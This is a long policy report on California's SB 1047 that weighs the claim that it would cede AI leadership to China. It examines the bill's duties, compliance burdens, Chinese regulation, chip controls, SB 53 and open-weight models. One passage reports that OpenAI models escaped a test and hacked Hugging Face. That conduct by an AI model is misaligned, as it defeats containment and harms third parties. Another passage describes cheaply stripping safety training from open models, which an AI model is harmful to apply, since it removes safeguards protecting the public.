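# The claim that California's SB 1047 would hand AI leadership to China

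## What SB 1047 required and what its opponents said about China

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

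The bill targeted frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. Many of them operate in California, so the state bill became a national dispute. Some opponents argued that it would make the United States lose its lead over China in AI. Investors, an AI company, policy groups and members of Congress made versions of this argument, some much stronger than others. Several prominent opponents explained their position without mentioning China.

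### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations of computing, at a cost of more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. An operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step by a computer. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, also produced a covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have reset the computing thresholds every year. The dollar amounts were set in the bill and would have changed only with inflation.

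The duties fell on the "developer", meaning whoever did the original training or a fine-tune above those lines. They were meant to prevent "critical harm", which the bill defined narrowly:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it
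- other grave harms of comparable severity

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere did not count.

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and build the ability to shut down the model and any copies still under the developer's control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test for critical harm, when it would order a shutdown, and what safeguards it would use. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and name senior staff responsible for compliance.

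Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. Each year, the developer had to review its protocol, have its chief technology officer or someone more senior sign a statement of compliance, and, from 2026, undergo an audit by an independent firm. It also had to report any safety incident within 72 hours, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run or modify it).

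The general standard was "reasonable care", roughly what a careful company would do in the same position. A court could weigh the quality of a developer's protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. Developers did not need official approval before training or releasing a model, so the bill did not create a licensing system. The state Attorney General would have enforced the duties through civil lawsuits, with penalties tied to the cost of training. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the agency's regulations.

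### The August amendments

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024 and the Senate first passed it on 21 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). In mid-August an Assembly committee rewrote important parts of it. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* lists the main changes:

- The criminal penalties went, and civil ones remained.
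- The Frontier Model Division, a planned regulator for AI alone, went too.
- Developers no longer had to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety. They had to exercise reasonable care, a lower standard.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning an existing model no longer counted as a developer.
- The Attorney General could seek civil penalties only after harm had occurred, although the enrolled text also allowed them for an imminent threat to public safety.

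The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August and the Senate agreed the next day.

Part of the best-known criticism concerns a text that the legislature never passed. The clearest example is the letter that Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, sent to Wiener on 2 August. The firm objected that officers would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury, that the Frontier Model Division would have unchecked discretion, and that the rules on fine-tuning had no minimum cost. The amendments addressed all three objections. The firm also warned that competitors could obtain a developer's confidential reports through a public records request, but the enrolled bill exempted both the protocol and the audit report from such requests.

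One of the firm's arguments about scope was weak even against the older text. The threshold for training a new model was 10^26 operations, while a threshold of 3 × 10^25 applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. In its letter, the firm used the lower figure to argue that the bill would soon reach many startups, counting at least three existing models above it, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Its argument about the trend was stronger. It cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year, a rate at which a developer would go from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about ten months.

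The firm's more basic complaint was that SB 1047 put duties on developers before they had sold or released anything, whereas American technology law usually applies when a product reaches consumers. The amended bill that reached Newsom's desk still imposed duties at that earlier stage.

### The versions that named China

The most forceful version came from Vinod Khosla, a venture investor and co-founder of Sun Microsystems. His op-ed ran in The Sacramento Bee, according to Khosla Ventures' *How a California bill could have national implications*, and Government Technology also ran it as *Calif. AI Bill Misunderstands Path of Progress*. Khosla says that OpenAI had reached an agreement with the federal AI Safety Institute "just last week", and the institute announced that agreement on 29 August 2024, so he was writing in early September about the final bill rather than an earlier draft.

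Khosla wrote that the real threat was "the danger of ceding technological leadership to China", where developers would work without the bill's constraints. His reasoning was roughly that China treats AI as a strategic asset and no American law will make it follow the same rules, while strict rules in California will drive important projects out of the state. He argued that whoever wins the technology race will also win in national security and cyber offence, and that advanced AI in Chinese hands is a much larger danger than "the small probabilities of sentient AI".

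Khosla's argument has a gap, because a project that leaves California may stay in the United States. His own example of regulatory flight is a set of green cement projects that moved from California to Utah. In places the op-ed says only that California would lose its leadership "to other states and countries", which is a more modest claim than losing it to China. Khosla also conceded that the bill's safety protocols were "reasonable steps", and asked for narrower legislation.

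The op-ed makes a second argument for the same conclusion, based on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which many people in this debate called "open source". Khosla cited Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who had warned that under the bill the leading open-source software used by Americans would come from "foreign nations". This could happen without any company leaving California, if American developers stopped releasing their weights while foreign developers continued.

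Doug Kelly's op-ed of 21 September, *States Play a Critical Role in America's AI Success* (Kelly, 2024), came closest to the claim's usual wording. It was also about the final bill, and warned that overreach like this bill's "risks handing China an advantage in the global tech race". Near the end, it makes a stronger claim, that the law "could hand" authoritarian countries "the reins of global technology leadership". An advantage falls well short of leadership, and Kelly did not explain how one would lead to the other. The op-ed argued that the law would make developers liable, slow open-source work and create uncertainty that deters investors.

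Andreessen Horowitz had been more careful a few weeks earlier. The firm wrote in a letter that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" to the best American models, citing a New York Times report of 25 July, and that this made it the worst time for new burdens. It also warned of "losing developers to other states and countries—including China". The first point is about timing, since a given delay does more harm when competitors are close behind. The second is about people or companies moving, and the evidence again concerned other American states, with Apple, HP and Tesla building or relocating in North Carolina and Texas. Where it makes this argument, the firm gives no example of an American AI developer that moved to China because of regulation.

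Two members of Congress used still milder words. Zoe Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and Anna Eshoo represented another part of Silicon Valley. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker that the United States led China in AI but that the lead was "by no means guaranteed", and that great care was needed to avoid damaging American innovation. They welcomed several of the amendments but thought that the bill, "even as amended", would be "adverse to the national interest". They argued that the American lead was too uncertain to risk for a law whose benefits they thought unproven, but they did not predict that China would take the lead.

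OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener two days later, also about the amended text. It mentioned China only in its case for federal rules, where it said a clear federal framework would help the United States "maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China". Separately, it worried that the bill would slow innovation, push engineers out of California and weaken the state's contribution to the American technological lead. A reader can combine the two passages into the claim that SB 1047 would help China, but OpenAI did not put it that way.

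The mildest version came from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Its *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation* warned of stifled innovation "at a time when China and other countries are looking to race ahead", mentioning China as background to a domestic argument. R Street also described the bill as a system of asking the state's permission "at every turn", which does not match the enrolled text.

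The argument was common enough that Economic Security, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, answered it during the campaign. The group said some opponents had "even gone so far" as to say that the bill would undercut California's ability to compete with China. It replied that there was no evidence for this and called the rules light-touch.

### Opponents who did not name China

Lofgren's first letter to Wiener, written on 7 August before the amendments, warned that the bill could have "a pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness in AI". The letter, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, does not mention China. Lofgren objected that the science of AI safety was immature, that the bill neglected present harms such as misinformation and discrimination, and that developers would stop releasing open-source models if they had to answer for other people's misuse. She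 added China to her public objections between 7 and 19 August. Her statement on the day of the veto, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), leaves China out and cites the need for empirical evidence and the federal government's role.

Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, did not mention China either. In his statement of 13 August, which appears in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, he predicted that the bill would punish individual entrepreneurs and small businesses and hurt "California's spirit of innovation".

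Two days later Khanna, Lofgren, Eshoo and five other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. The passages in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* concern immature safety methods, neglected present-day harms, open-source software and risks to California's economy, and do not mention China. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed". Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported that she wanted California to lead in AI while protecting consumers, data and intellectual property.

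In its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), dated 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would "stifle positive U.S. advancements" and deter small firms from using open-source models. The letter did not compare the U.S. with any other country. Two technology trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), went further on 30 August, telling Newsom that the bill would "weaken U.S. national security".

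Newsom's (2024) veto message does not mention China. His main criticism was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He said the bill might curtail innovation, but he expressly disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law on transparency for frontier developers.

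Governor Newsom's stated reasons for the veto do not include the China argument. It may have influenced him privately, but the veto is poor evidence that it persuaded him.

### The argument in four premises

Put together from its strongest versions, the argument needs four premises:

1. The bill would burden American AI developers materially.
2. Chinese developers would escape that burden.
3. The difference would be large enough to shift the lead to China, either in frontier models or in open-weight models.
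4. Losing the lead would endanger security more than the risks that the bill addressed.

Opponents focused mostly on the burden the bill would place on AI developers. Senator Scott Wiener's office disputed that burden in a press release on the Assembly vote, describing the bill as a "light touch" measure that put into law what the largest AI companies had already promised to do. If that is right, the bill added little burden, and the rest of the opponents' argument has little support. Whether Chinese developers would escape the bill's requirements, as Khosla assumed, depends on whether it covered foreign companies that offered their models in California.

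Opponents paid the least attention to how much the bill would slow American companies, although a law can slow them somewhat and still leave them in the lead. Khosla, Kelly, OpenAI, and Lofgren and Eshoo did not estimate how many months the bill would delay a developer, or how many months ahead American developers were. They also did not compare the bill with other influences on the race, such as the federal export controls that limit Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips.

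The last premise compares dangers, and only Khosla made that comparison openly. He weighed Chinese leadership against "sentient AI", which the bill did not mention. Its drafters were concerned about biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and crimes by poorly supervised systems. Someone who takes those dangers seriously could accept that the bill would narrow the American lead and still want it passed.

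## Whether the bill would have slowed American companies more than Chinese ones

### What the duties would have added

The largest American developers had already promised much of what SB 1047 required. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models before release, let outsiders test them, protect unreleased weights and report publicly on what the models could do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and define the risks they would not tolerate. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits.

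Wiener (2024) relied heavily on this overlap. In an open letter of 1 July 2024, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, he wrote that the large labs had "already publicly committed to perform this safety testing". A law would hold them to that commitment when their leadership or competitive position changed. OpenAI partly supported the point in its letter opposing the bill, where it said the federal commitments "reinforced our existing practices".

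The bill went beyond what the companies had promised by requiring an annual outside audit, a signed statement to the Attorney General, incident reports within 72 hours, and test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. The duties also applied before any use beyond training and evaluation, which would probably include a company giving a new model to its own engineers for everyday work. The California Legislature's final text also required cloud providers to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines that customer was using.

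The bill imposed no waiting period. A developer would have had to send its first statement of compliance within 30 days after putting a model to use, so any delay would have come from the developer's own testing and caution.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what complying with SB 1047 would have cost. The closest figures are for a 2024 federal proposal to make developers of advanced models report to the Commerce Department every quarter. Rinehart (2025) reviewed them in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* The department expected 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Three industry groups called that far too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots for estimates, which ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. The highest dollar figure in the review was $815,500 a year, from the head of a crypto payments company.

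That is less than 1% of the cost of the cheapest training run that SB 1047 would have covered. SB 1047 required much more than quarterly reports, so complying with it would have cost more. Even at ten times that figure, compliance would have cost about 8% of a $100 million run and a far smaller share of the largest ones. For a frontier developer, the money probably mattered less than its safety staff's time and the risk of a late release.

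### Fines, injunctions and legal uncertainty

The maximum civil penalty for a developer would have been 10% of the market cost of the computing used in training for a first violation, and 30% for each later one. For a model with $100 million of training compute, that is $10 million and then $30 million. The state could have collected only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. This was a lower threshold than "critical harm", since a single injury could be enough. A developer that had met its duties would have owed no penalty, even after a disaster.

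Besides fines, the Attorney General could have sought damages, punitive damages, legal fees and an injunction. The final text allowed an injunction even if no harm had occurred, whereas Wiener's July letter had described a narrower law, in which the state could sue only after a catastrophe. An injunction was the most serious threat to a company in a race because a court could have held back a model for months, though the state would first have had to persuade a judge that the developer was breaking the law.

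The two sides also disagreed about how much of this liability was new. Wiener pointed out that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users often block negligence claims for purely financial losses. This objection had merit, and the final bill went beyond existing law by voiding contract terms that waived or shifted liability under the bill. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the bill's main addition to existing law was transparency.

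Opponents worried more about uncertainty than about the fines. Fortune (2024) reported in July their complaint that the wording was vague and left developers afraid of liability for what customers did with a model. Andreessen Horowitz added that the industry had no standard measures of AI safety for auditors to apply. The firm wrote that courts might eventually settle the bill's meaning, but that the chilling effect would come in the short term, when AI development mattered most.

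The August amendments partly addressed this concern. "Reasonable care" is a familiar standard from negligence law, and a company whose protocol matched those of its rivals would have had a decent defence. But no court had decided what reasonable care means for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, so a cautious legal department could have advised waiting. This is the most plausible way the bill could have caused real delay, and nobody has measured it.

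### Leaving California

Many opponents predicted that companies would move. The National Venture Capital Association warned in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that compliance costs would push startups "to relocate to other states or nations". Google told lawmakers that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to LAist (2024). In a passage that Opportunity Now reprinted, Representative Lofgren said companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Her example was Meta, which had recently decided not to release in Europe an advanced multimodal model, one that handles images as well as text.

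Meta's decision to withhold a model from Europe is weaker evidence against SB 1047 than it appears. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, but Axios reported in July 2024 that the company's difficulty was with European data protection law, which limits how it can train on users' posts, rather than with the EU's new AI Act. Andreessen Horowitz also cited Apple, which was delaying AI features in Europe because of an EU competition law for large platforms. Neither company was avoiding safety tests like those in SB 1047. Meta also kept developing the model and offered it elsewhere, so European customers went without a product while American AI development continued.

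OpenAI's experience in Europe suggests otherwise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. By August 2025 OpenAI had announced that it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

Moving out of California would have helped a company only if the bill did not apply to developers based elsewhere. The startup accelerator Y Combinator had argued that companies outside the state would be free of the burden. Wiener answered that the bill, like the state's privacy law, covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill's text did not tie coverage to doing business in the state.

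The firm was right about the wording, and the final version of the bill did not fix the problem. Its definition of "developer" did not require a company to operate, sell or train anything in California. The privacy law, by contrast, expressly applies to companies that do business in the state.

Companies might not have escaped the bill by moving out of California. Andreessen Horowitz relied on a presumption that state laws apply only within the state, and a court might well have used it to narrow the bill. But states have considerable power under the Constitution to regulate what companies sell to their residents. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in tight confinement, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of those pigs. Most of the justices kept an older test under which a state law fails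 if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047 would fail this test because its benefits to California were "essentially nil".

California could probably have applied the release duties to a Texas company selling its model to Californians. Its legal case would have been weaker for training that took place in Texas, and weakest against a company with no Californian customers or operations. A frontier developer could have avoided the bill completely only by giving up a very large market. Even if a developer had avoided it by moving to another state, California would have lost jobs and tax revenue without China benefiting.

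### Whether Chinese developers would have escaped

Because the bill did not require a developer to have a link to California, it covered developers in Beijing as well as San Francisco. California could have sued a Chinese company that served customers in the state, and perhaps collected from its American assets. A judgment against a developer with no customers in California and no American assets would have had little force, because a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce it. Khosla was therefore largely right that the bill could not bind China's AI industry.

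Some Chinese developers would have been exempt because their models cost too little to train, regardless of whether the bill could have been enforced against them. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in late 2024 cost about $5.6 million in rented computing, far below the bill's $100 million threshold. An American company training a model at that cost would also have been exempt.

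Khosla also argued, in the op-ed that Government Technology carried, that Chinese developers worked without the bill's constraints. They did, but they were regulated under Chinese law. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023, six months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. A company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice it waits for clearance before launch, which is closer to a licence than anything in SB 1047.

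The assessment mostly covers content. A technical standard from February 2024 required companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and required models to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions they should not answer. The standard listed 31 risks, beginning with material that threatens state power or "socialist core values" and including discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. The tests included little on weapons and cyberattacks, the main concerns of SB 1047. The measures exempt research and any model that a company does not offer to the public in China. A Chinese lab could therefore train a model without the duties that SB 1047 would have imposed at that stage, but it faced a stricter check before a public launch in China.

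China has since added to these rules. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and a fuller national standard for generative AI security took effect that November. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would restrict the deployment of some models abroad, but not foreign users' access through websites and apps. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports.

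Some Chinese developers have also made voluntary promises, including Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that was one of the sixteen to sign the Seoul commitments. SB 1047 would have made legal duties to prevent catastrophic harm stricter in the United States than in China, but China had stricter content rules.

### The effect of chip supply

Chinese developers have usually named chips as their main constraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. He also estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result, because their training methods and use of data were each about half as efficient.

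Washington has since tightened the restrictions. Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A federal rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, though Moonshot has some reason to stress the damage.

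Moonshot's forecast gives a rough sense of scale, since it implies a delay of about six months for each major release. To slow American developers as much, SB 1047 would have had to delay each of their releases by half a year, and it is hard to see which of its duties would have done that without a court order. The bill could still have narrowed the American lead a little, but reversing it would have taken a much larger burden than any its opponents documented. The bill's rules for cloud providers might even have helped the United States by making it harder for a Chinese lab to rent large amounts of American computing power anonymously.

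### SB 53 as a partial test

Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law, a year after vetoing SB 1047. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its most extensive requirements on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The law firm ZwillGen listed the main SB 1047 requirements that SB 53 dropped.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
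|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, for large developers |
| Safety duties before training | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Annual independent audit | Yes, from 2026 | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
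| Maximum penalty for developers | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state. According to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*, the law defines catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

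The argument about China came up again while the legislature was considering this milder bill. In OpenAI's letter to Newsom of 11 August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) argued that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit from rules that burdened their American competitors with inconsistent standards. This was more direct than anything in OpenAI's letter on SB 1047.

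Lehane asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He also wrote that the EU code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. If so, a company that followed the code would have had little extra to do in California apart from paperwork, and that extra work would have given Chinese companies little advantage.

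A year later, in August 2026, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). By then OpenAI's own models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. SB 53 did not cover the incident, and Wiener called this a mistake in the law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In October Anthropic told Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General a similar power.

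These requests are imperfect evidence about the burden, because OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing failure and large companies can absorb rules that smaller rivals find expensive. But the two companies would hardly have asked for stricter rules if they had expected those rules to end the United States' lead.

No frontier developer is reported to have left California or delayed a model because of SB 53. Development has not visibly slowed either. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes "striking advances" in mathematics and coding in the year after the law passed.

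This counts against the broad prediction that any California safety law would drive AI companies away. It is much weaker evidence about SB 1047, because SB 53 left out the duties most likely to delay a model. Illinois may provide a better test of one of those duties, outside safety audits. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the state's 2026 frontier AI law is the first in the country to require outside safety auditors.

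## Whether the bill would have left open-weight AI to China

Companies that publish their model weights had a further worry about SB 1047, because anyone can copy published weights, train them further and remove their safeguards, and the company cannot take them back. Opponents argued that the bill would make the original developer responsible for what others did with those copies. In their view, American companies would then keep their weights private and people who relied on open models would turn to foreign ones, so China could gain even if the best closed models remained American.

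### The argument opponents made

Midha (2024), a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, put the argument most bluntly in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, likening the bill to making carmakers liable for every accident in a car that its driver had modified and predicting that it would drive AI development "underground or offshore". Midha was discussing an early draft and overstated its requirements by claiming that developers would have to prove that nobody could misuse their models. The draft required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than certainty.

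Many startups cannot afford to train a model from scratch, so they had a lot to lose if companies stopped releasing open weights. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported critics' fear that liability would discourage companies like Meta from releasing them. A coalition letter from the R Street Institute conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier.

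Lofgren and Eshoo similarly argued that the amended bill would push developers towards closed models, and worried that much of the open-source community would move to "another jurisdiction". They also argued that California could not stop someone from releasing a modified model in another state, from which Californians could still download it. That weakens the case about China, because a model released from Texas is still American. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, told Newsom that his company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. He added that moving to another state was much easier than moving to another country.

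The best-known warning about foreign models came from the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, as reported in Khosla's op-ed. The version in Government Technology quotes only two words from him, "foreign nations", and gives no source for them. Two statements under Stoica's own name were less specific. In Gizmodo's *AI's Future Hangs in the Balance With California Law*, he said open source was "our best hope to stay ahead" because it allowed transparent safety tests. He is also listed first among the 228 signatories of *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter that warned of harm to open-source development and to California but did not mention China.

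Some defenders of open models expected a different result. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched, said the bill would increase "reliance on proprietary systems". An essay in Tech Policy Press predicted that the United States would depend on a few firms selling "paywalled AI technology". Many customers who lost access to new Llama models might have paid OpenAI or Google instead. Chinese models would have appealed mainly to people who need the weights, such as researchers and companies that want to keep data on their own machines.

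### Shutting down copies on other people's computers

Critics of the early drafts objected strongly to the shutdown duty, which they called a "kill switch". CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, reported that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, raised this objection. No company can switch off copies of a model on other people's computers, so requiring it would have banned open release in practice.

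Wiener replied in July 2024 that the duty was never meant to cover copies outside the developer's control, and that a recent amendment made this "crystal clear". The bill was still not entirely clear on this because, as Andreessen Horowitz pointed out, the wording about control applied only to derivatives, the bill's term for copies and modified versions, and not to the covered model itself.

The final text closed this gap. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any model or derivative "controlled by" a developer. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explained that a company that had released its weights did not have to shut down other people's copies. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the August amendments also removed shutdown and deletion from the remedies that the bill named for courts. Judges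 could still have ordered other relief they thought appropriate.

Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called this a special exemption for open models and saw a danger in it, since nobody could withdraw an open model that turned out to be harmful. The kill-switch objection does not apply to the bill that Newsom vetoed, though it was reasonable in early summer.

### Duties that covered released copies

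Other duties had no such limit. Under the California Legislature's final text, a developer had to take reasonable care to keep the model and its derivatives from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, and to make the actions of derivatives traceable. The ban on risky releases also covered harm that a derivative might cause or "materially enable".

A company that keeps its weights private can meet these duties by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what passes through its servers, closing suspicious accounts and fixing mistakes quickly. A company that releases its weights has to rely mostly on the model's training, which other people can undo cheaply. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

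The bill would have required a developer's testing procedure to assess the risks of later modifications, expressly including the removal of safeguards. Before publishing weights, a company would therefore have had to consider what the model could do without its safeguards. If it could give serious help with a biological weapon, the company could hardly have published the weights, though it might still have sold access to the model through its own servers. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Wiener thought the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks "upstream" without unduly burdening open models.

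OpenAI later showed that such testing is possible. In July 2025 it postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety tests, then released it weeks later, on 5 August. Its researchers had fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that it added little to what existing open models, including Chinese ones, could already do.

That comparison with other open models would also have mattered under SB 1047. DeepSeek-V3 was too small to be a covered model, so the bill's exemption for information that people could reasonably get elsewhere could have applied to information available from it. Calvin added that a developer would not be liable if a malicious person could have built the dangerous model just as easily without the developer's help. Better Chinese open models would therefore have made it easier for an American developer to defend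 releasing a similar one. The defence would have been much weaker for a company whose open model was well ahead of the others, the kind opponents most wanted American companies to release.

### Responsibility for modified copies

Responsibility for a fine-tuned copy depended on how much the fine-tuner had spent. According to Gizmodo, the June draft held anyone who spent more than 25% of the original training cost responsible for the result. The final bill replaced that percentage with fixed thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

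Gandhi's *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to House Democrats from the bill's co-sponsor Encode Justice, described this only as a $10 million threshold. In practice the threshold was higher, because a fine-tuner took over responsibility only by both spending $10 million and using 3 × 10^25 operations. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for training Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At $2 an hour, a fairly low price for 2024, 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost nearly $50 million. Very few people spend that much on modifying someone else's model, so the original developer would have remained answerable for almost every modified copy.

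The clause on smaller fine-tunes, section 22602(f)(3), was oddly worded. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it covered a $20 million fine-tune but not a $200 one that removed a model's safeguards.

Lawyers read the clause differently. Pillsbury treated any fine-tuned covered model as a derivative. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, wrote that the fine-tuning had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which is the opposite of the clause's wording. Mowshowitz assumed that the original developer was responsible for every fine-tune that cost less than $10 million. The odd wording was probably a drafting mistake. Foley & Lardner (2024), describing the July draft, gave a computing limit for derivatives but no dollar figure. The August amendments added the $10 million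 floor to protect small fine-tuners.

The literal reading would probably not have protected the original developer. The ban on risky releases applied to the covered model as well as its derivatives, and a court could have found that publishing the model materially enabled the harm caused by a cheaply altered copy. But a company would have had to decide whether to publish its weights before any court had settled the question. This uncertainty is the best support in the final text for the opponents' argument.

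People who only used open models, or modified them at low cost, would have had no duties under the bill. A startup would have been equally free to build on Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. The bill could therefore have sent users to Chinese models only by reducing the supply of American ones.

### How large the open models were

All these duties applied only to models that were large enough. A common estimate of training compute, in operations, is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) that the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), times the number of training tokens. The table applies this estimate to the developers' published figures.

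| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta, previewed April 2025) | 288 billion | over 30 trillion | about 5 × 10^25 | about 50% |
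| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, April 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% |

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover it. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces the computation. Meta's largest open model was also well below the threshold. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) had argued in June that the bill as written would cover almost no large models, and that a version that did cover them would block large open releases entirely.

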